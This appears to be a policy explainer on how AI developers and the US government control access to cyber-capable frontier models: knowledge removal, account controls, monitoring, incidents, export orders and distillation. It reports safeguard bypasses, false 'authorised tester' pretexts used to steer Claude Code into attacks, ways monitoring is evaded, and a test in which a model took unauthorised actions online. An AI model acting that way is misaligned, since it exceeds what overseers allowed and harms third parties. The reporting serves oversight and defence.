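Open-weight models are harder still to protect. In a July statement on these models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said modular training might make them safer. But the recovery test simulated an attacker with only half a million tokens of text, and Roland and colleagues expect someone with much more text or computing power to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. The virology module learned from published papers, so much of that text is easy to find. Removing knowledge of a published subject makes it harder to get, but the adapter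 experiments show that a developer can add virology to a model that never learned it, and an attacker with the weights and the same papers could try the same thing.

Cybersecurity poses a different problem, because its access tiers depend on what a user does with knowledge that defenders and attackers share. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. Switching it off would weaken the model for malware analysts as well as attackers. A developer would struggle to train separate defensive and offensive modules, because a paper that explains a flaw belongs in the training data for both. Writing an exploit also depends on general programming skill, which is in the core. A cybersecurity module might help a developer give approved users more access than the public, but the developer would still need filters to give analysts and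 attack testers different access.

The other experiments also suggest that technical skills are hard to separate. Removing a model's Perl skills often damaged its Bash skills. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from another model, Gemma 4, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning reversed most of the drop. The low cybersecurity scores after REX come from a multiple-choice test, which can't show whether a model has lost the ability to break into a network, so they are weak evidence that it can't carry out attacks.

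A user might also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Roland and colleagues' work asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can learn continually or work out missing facts for themselves. Someone replied that it would, because the developer of a hosted model could watch for users feeding it large amounts of virology, and an attacker would need computing power to process all that text. But the developer would again need a classifier to watch for such users, and could not monitor what someone gives to a downloaded model.

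## Watching approved users and withdrawing access

A developer approves a user based on what it knows at the time. Afterwards, a thief may steal the account, a colleague may borrow the login, or a tester may change jobs and keep her access. An approved firm may also accept a job that the target's owner never agreed to.

Theft is the best documented of these. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals repeatedly stole customers' API keys. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

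The victim pays for the thief's work, and the activity appears under the victim's name. A stolen account is especially useful if its owner is approved to write exploits, because requests for exploits from that account look normal. Some criminals specifically seek restricted models. One Russian-speaking attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. None of the routes worked.

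### Account controls

| Control | Failure it addresses | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | A fake website or message tricks a user into giving up her login | Malicious software on her own computer |
| Short-lived API keys, or none | A thief keeps using a stolen key | Damage done before the key expires |
| User limits | Access spreads to staff who don't need it | A dishonest member of the approved team |
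| Separate workspaces | Customers or other staff get relaxed safeguards by accident | Misuse by people inside the workspace |
| Network restrictions | A thief uses a stolen key from elsewhere, or a model reaches systems it shouldn't | An intruder already inside the company's network |
| Bans on resale | People whom the developer never checked use an approved account | Resale that the developer fails to notice |

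OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical security key that holds a login credential nobody can copy off it. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. The key also makes an account harder to share. Users who already had access had until October 1, 2026 to comply. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two upper tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on December 15.

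On the same date, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys for Defense Access, where keys must currently expire within seven days. It recommends having programs prove their identity to receive temporary credentials, leaving no permanent credential to steal. On the same help page, Anthropic requires applicants for the upper tiers to attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but tells them in the setup instructions to turn keys off.

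A seven-day limit would have cut off the thief who used one key for three weeks, unless he could also steal its replacement. But attackers may need far less than a week. In another intrusion by the same collective, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The caps of 75 and 25 users on Anthropic's upper tiers include every administrator of the organisation. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. The organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application, and it is responsible for removing anyone who leaves that team.

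Outbound network controls, which Anthropic also requires for the upper tiers, limit what a company's computers can connect to. They matter even when the user is honest and nobody has stolen the account, because the model can exceed its instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute was running the model without its cybersecurity safeguards and had deliberately given it internet access.

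When a company sells a product built on a model, the developer has checked the company but not its customers. Anthropic can approve a defensive product if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Each product needs its own approval from Anthropic, and a company that sells one without approval can be removed from the programme. OpenAI's ban on sharing access also covers embedding that access in a product.

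### Storing conversations for 30 days

Account controls don't stop an approved user with bad intentions, so the developer also has to watch what users do. A filter that checks one request at a time will miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only when a system compares many requests.

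Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has stored all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions. It deletes them after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default, no employee can read them. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

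The three-week use of a stolen key would fit within this period. An attacker who spread the work over several months could prevent all of it from being examined together, unless an early step was flagged.

Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer keeps nothing after answering a request. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reported that the rule overrode businesses' existing agreements, with no opt-out. Banks, law firms and drug companies often have legal duties about who may see their data, so some could not easily use the new models.

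In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular" and a real risk to the business, especially if competitors did not follow. The report also gave customers a reason to accept the rule. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had seen attackers use hijacked accounts and keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests together.

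### Monitoring without reading

OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems that look for patterns across requests while the customer keeps the data. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards soon afterwards.

| | Who holds the conversations | Who learns of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic, whose reviewers may read the flagged conversation |
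| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, whose own staff review it |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form under the customer's keys | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |

Warning the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief. It works badly when the customer is misusing the model, because a dishonest testing firm, for example, would receive the warning about its own conduct.

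Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* does not explain how the company would learn of a pattern that a customer chose to ignore, though Anthropic still runs its immediate filters on all traffic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) addresses this problem by giving OpenAI a limited signal that it can use to decide whether to act, but its staff can't see the conversation behind the signal.

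Anthropic's system was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, eligible organisations can use the Fable models internally with nothing stored. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may withdraw this arrangement for reasons including misuse.

OpenAI handles data storage separately from security approval, so joining Daybreak does not change what OpenAI stores. The exception is GPT-6 Cyber, which customers can use with zero data retention only after setting up Private Safety Processing.

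### The Claude Mythos Preview leak

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. They had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) wrote on April 23 that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

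Anthropic's August risk report describes what is probably the same incident, since the dates and the type of vendor match. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises it. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which prepare and rate material for training models, had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed that route of access the same day. Nobody took the model's parameters or accessed customer data.

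The response was fast, but nearly all of the exposure came before Anthropic learned of it from an outsider. The contractors were not among the organisations that Anthropic had chosen for Project Glasswing. Choosing partners carefully gives little protection if the developer's suppliers can reach the same model under weaker checks.

A second fault on the contractors' platforms kept Anthropic's filters against biological weapons from blocking anything there from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had checked, had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of what the filters would have flagged, so no reviewer saw those conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that before April, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

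Anthropic then had a model check every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that other faults of this kind were more likely than it had thought, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

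### The campaign by false security testers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that the attackers used fairly unsophisticated tools and succeeded in only a handful of cases. They had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running authorised tests.

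Anthropic found this campaign itself after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It also improved its systems for detecting such attacks.

The group had no special approval. A verification programme makes a claim like theirs less useful, because the safeguards depend on the account's tier. But by September 2026, the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

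### What is known about approved users

There is little public evidence about misuse by approved users. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved a Fable or Mythos model. This is encouraging, because those are the models Anthropic restricts most. But the report covers only selected cases. It is also unclear whether any of the attackers had approval, because the other cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and until October Anthropic's verification programme covered several Opus models and one Sonnet.

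One researcher reported getting ransomware from Claude Opus 4.7 while testing the limits, but nobody was attacked.

Good credentials do not rule out criminal conduct either. The September report describes an extortionist who claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies he had also broken into and extorted. A record of such rewards could help an applicant look like a legitimate researcher.

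### Narrowing, removal and appeal

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw an organisation's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. For example, it could move a testing firm from Red Team Access to Defense Access, which would still let the firm analyse malware but no longer let it write exploits. Anthropic's help page explains how rejected applicants can reapply but describes no separate appeal for removed members.

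OpenAI removes individuals' access if they turn off the required account security, no longer have a valid physical key or lose their eligible plan, and it tells them which requirement changed. Someone who lost access over account security has to fix the problem and then repeat the identity check. OpenAI does not guarantee approval or let its support staff overrule the result. People who lose access keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts and chats.

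Losing a key does not by itself end her approval. She can log in with another registered key or start recovery with a saved code. Recovery involves a 48-hour wait, which could be a serious problem for a self-employed analyst during an attack, but it also gives the owner time to notice a thief trying to take over the account.

Appeals matter because most of the users a monitoring system flags may be legitimate. The screening process in the earlier example admitted 8,910 legitimate users and 10 malicious ones. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the malicious users in the first month and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 9 malicious users and about 89 legitimate ones, so roughly ten of every eleven flagged users would be legitimate.

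If the developer removed every flagged user and the error rate stayed the same, it would lose about 11% of its honest users in a year (1 − 0.99¹²), assuming independent errors. It could instead suspend the riskiest permissions first, review the evidence, and quickly restore access if the flag was a mistake. This would immediately cut off an attacker's access to the most dangerous help, while interrupting an honest tester's work for a day or two.

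Reviewing the evidence is harder when the developer can't see it. Under OpenAI's private system, customers who want to appeal can share the relevant conversations. A testing firm that has promised its clients never to do that must either break the promise or accept the decision. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges of such designs.

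### Signs that a programme is failing

The April incidents suggest that one sign of weak monitoring is journalists or informants discovering unauthorised use before the developer does. Another is a long gap between the first misuse and its discovery, even if the response then takes only minutes.

A fall in warnings can be misleading. The contractors' platforms produced none for eleven months because the fault had also disabled the records. A developer can test for such faults by sending requests that should trigger a warning. It can send them through every route to the model, including those that vendors and its own staff use.

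The records of individual accounts may also show signs of misuse. For example, a firm approved to test its own network may start asking about systems it doesn't own, or an account may be active at times and from places that don't fit its team. If most people who appeal get their access back, the monitoring is probably too strict. If the developer never removes anyone, either its screening is excellent or its monitoring isn't working, and outsiders can't tell which without more information.

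The companies' programme pages do not list how many users each company has in each tier, how many it has removed and why, how many it has restored, or how long misuse usually continues before anyone notices. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of what triggers a warning would help attackers avoid one. Yearly totals would reveal much less, and they would allow a bank or a government to compare the two programmes.

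## When the government decides who is trusted

At first, AI companies in the United States chose their own trusted users. The White House objected in spring 2026 when Anthropic wanted to enlarge Project Glasswing, but had no formal process for approving members. On June 2, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary process. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's two strongest models, and by July the government was reportedly approving the companies' lists of partners.

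### Executive Order 14409

In the order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework that developers could join if they wished. It has three main parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cybersecurity skills.
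2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select trusted partners, which get early access to the model.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than that. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases.

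The order doesn't define "trusted partners", as Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* points out. It also has no rule for what happens when a developer and the government disagree about a partner. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The companies' own programmes have had trouble reaching such organisations.

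Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only what officials may do under the order. Another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies might come to treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

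### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved Glasswing members. Government officials had helped test Fable 5 beforehand. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying the government had also approved the release.

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic responded. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic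 said the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, who might have been needed to fix the problem.

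Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, even though American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using them. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Most subscribers had never shown the company an identity document. Even a driver's license, which Anthropic accepts from applicants to its security programme, usually doesn't show citizenship.

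| Period in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Approved Glasswing members | Anyone with an eligible account |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | US organisations on a government list | No customers |
| From July 1 | US organisations on the list, with more to follow | Anyone with an eligible account |

Lutnick sent the list with a second letter on June 26. He exempted the named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An organisation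 could therefore pass all of Anthropic's checks and still lose access if the government removed it from the list.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

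### What changed before the models returned

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Models less capable than Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

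If those results are right, attackers could still get everything in the report elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Sacks described the bypass as much more serious, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lutnick's letter contained no technical details that outsiders could use to test either account.

The main technical change was the new classifier targeting the reported technique, which Anthropic had counted among the probably harmless requests in its safety margin. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already considered the old safeguards that strong, the new classifier is unlikely to be the only reason Commerce changed its mind.

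Anthropic's promises may have mattered more. It offered officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and its reports on attackers before publication. It also set aside computing power for government tests. Some of this resembled the voluntary cooperation described in the June 2 order, but Anthropic now risked losing its right to serve foreign customers if it stopped cooperating.

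The order hurt defenders because approved users of Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks, although the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's filters. That was about a tenth of the roughly five months between the release of Mythos 5 and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that roughly matched it. More than 80 security executives and specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".

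### Is a model's answer an export?

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, employed developers in Canada. Commerce's order treated their use of the model as an export, even though they only sent prompts to a server and received answers, and the model itself did not move.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a license for particular transactions and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to specific buyers. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

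Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Four members of Congress asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that they said the same law requires.

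The other ground is a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities give this fear some factual basis. But the order applied equally to people from countries the regulation does not cover, such as Canada.

Commerce also has to show that an export took place. An export usually means sending a controlled item out of the country, but a company can also make a "deemed export" by releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats that release as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. For example, showing controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle could count as exporting them to India.

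Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

- **The model's weights.** These are the clearest case of technology, but users of a hosted model never receive them. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **The model's answers.** Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so some attack code might qualify. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter named the models and not any category of answer.
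- **Use of the running model.** The order covers this, but it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

The Commerce Department's export office concluded in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer source code or technology. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years. The office added in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

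Commerce could reply that hosted models differ from ordinary software because they can be distilled. A foreign company can collect thousands of a model's answers and use them to train its own model to copy the original's abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay compares those answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If handing over the program itself is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why handing over a model's answers would be. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. Commerce would still have to explain how a model that stayed on its server had been exported to those users.

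Legion sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether the order was lawful, and another company that wanted to contest such a letter would have to bring its own case.

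### GPT-5.6's first customers

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

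Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this period, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement said it had "shared" their participation with the government (Fortune, 2026), which sounds milder than asking permission. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved the participants.

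OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on July 9, after 13 days of limited access. It had described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, and Altman wrote publicly that the process was not quite the best one. No legal order required the limit. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce had cut off Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could harm the company.

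In July, the government's role reportedly became ongoing. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises a CNBC report that the partner lists for both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. One of CNBC's sources said the White House would approve companies through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The first part of that reply is consistent with the report, because the government could let a company set its release date and still choose the first customers.

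### The unpublished framework

On August 4, three days after the deadline in Trump's order, officials discussed the framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework that month. Forlini (2026), writing earlier in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the text was final.

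What outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes these terms:

- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Developers submit models that are nearly ready for launch, not early versions.
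- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review, submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access records, and employees' access is limited.

The last term could cover a developer's internal use of a powerful model before release, which most release rules miss. That use may last for months, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly involved an unreleased model. But if the limit applied to the developer's own engineers, it could also slow the repair of any fault the reviewers found.

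The plan exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This spares their developers a delay, but the government would review models that a company can still change after release and not those that nobody can recall. Some open-weight developers told Nolan that the exemption might hurt them, because customers could prefer a closed model that looks government-approved.

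Secrecy may also discourage companies that were not briefed from participating, because they know too little about what they would be joining. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports this concern.

### Who is a trusted partner?

For businesses that want access, the list of partners matters more than the testing rules. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". By then the government had approved at least two groups, the organisations cleared for Mythos 5 and the roughly 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview. It was also reportedly reviewing the lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. It has not explained whether all these groups belong to one list or whether approval for one company's model counts towards approval for another's.

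A testing firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access can look up which certificates and records it needs, but there is no published standard for trusted partner status. If the government turns the firm down for that status, the firm can't tell whether the reason was weak security, foreign ownership, a shortage of places or a political objection.

In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In October 2026, Lawfare described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Officials were still refusing to publish the framework in November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing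 Framework*.

In early December, Anthropic's help pages disclosed one part of the government's role, the joint review of applications for Specialized Access. Applicants for Anthropic's lower tiers received no such notice, so the publicly disclosed government approval covered only the most dangerous work.

### Secret knowledge and national risk

A government may know things about an applicant that an AI company cannot find out. For example, the NSA might know that a foreign intelligence service controls a testing firm with all the right certificates, but be unable to share its evidence. Government review could therefore catch some of the well-funded attackers who are most likely to pass a company's checks.

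Governments also have a stronger claim than developers to decide how much risk the public should accept. A cyberattack on a power grid would harm people who have never used an AI model, and a developer has a financial reason to judge its own product safe. Anthropic, for example, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks before the June order. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

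The June case gives little support to the argument from secret knowledge. The known trigger was a report by Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Officials may have had undisclosed intelligence, and Christakis acknowledges in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. But War on the Rocks argues that even a sound technical case needs a structured process, so that the government doesn't just take one technology company's word over another's.

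Accountability also depends on people knowing what the government decided and why. The four members of Congress had to ask Lutnick which criteria he had used, whether he had held other companies' models to the same standard, and who could restore access. In August, Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that a civilian agency should oversee advanced AI so that people can see and question its work. The bipartisan bill would create a civilian-led federal system.

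### Favouritism and foreign competition

Some people suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable capabilities. The government's request to OpenAI ten days later weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it. OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after launch. Without published criteria, the government can't easily show that it treated the two companies alike.

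Favouritism could also affect customers. Approved companies get the best security tools weeks before their competitors, and the largest AI developers have seen rules that smaller ones have not. A company with good connections in Washington therefore has an advantage over an equally careful one without them, though this does not show that officials chose partners for political or commercial reasons.

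Critics also warn that American delays help foreign developers. On the day CNBC reported the new approval rules, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had defended the June order, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI, though the United States can regulate AI better at home.

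The delays were short compared with the months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and went 19 days without Fable 5. Foreign developers could gain more from the uncertainty than from the delays. A bank that builds its security work around an American model now has to consider that the government could shut the model off overnight, as happened on June 12, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded model that the bank runs itself.

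Publishing the rules would reduce that uncertainty without revealing secret intelligence. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest Commerce could use an existing temporary category in its export rules to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. The government could also publish what a trusted partner must prove and how to appeal a refusal, while keeping its evidence about particular applicants secret. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to set the standards and the process if the government wants to keep switching advanced models on and off.

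## Keeping out hostile countries and letting in allies

The June directive applied to every foreign national, whether from an ally such as Canada or a rival such as China. The AI companies' rules, however, treat countries differently. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Companies from countries including Russia, North Korea and Iran also can't buy access from Anthropic, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

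### Blocking by location and by owner

A Chinese company can get around a location block by signing up through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to such subsidiaries. It bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, including any that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Chinese company can't use Claude, even if all its staff work in Singapore.

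Anthropic keeps out Chinese-controlled companies because Chinese law can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want. Anthropic also feared that their subsidiaries would use Claude's answers to train competing models.

Ownership is harder to check than location. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the applicant. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company a 36% stake in the applicant, but it controls both firms. The general wording about control probably covers this case, but Anthropic would have to know about the holding company to apply it.

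### Finding resold accounts

Many Chinese users reach Claude through resellers known as transfer stations. A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or uses stolen API keys, and passes its customers' requests through them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned.

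Limits on individual accounts catch only careless resellers. At its peak, a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. But Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, once spread almost 300,000 requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, and an ordinary customer could easily send more.

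Anthropic looks for links between accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised activity and thousands of variations on one prompt. It tries to trace a whole network to one organisation so that it can ban the accounts together. If it suspects resale or use from a blocked country, it can also demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it.

### The distillation campaigns

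Distillation is a normal technique, and AI companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals doing it secretly and without permission. In 2026 it published two sets of figures on requests to Claude that it traced to Chinese companies:

| Company | Disclosed in February | Disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May–July |
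| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The September disclosure also covers SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

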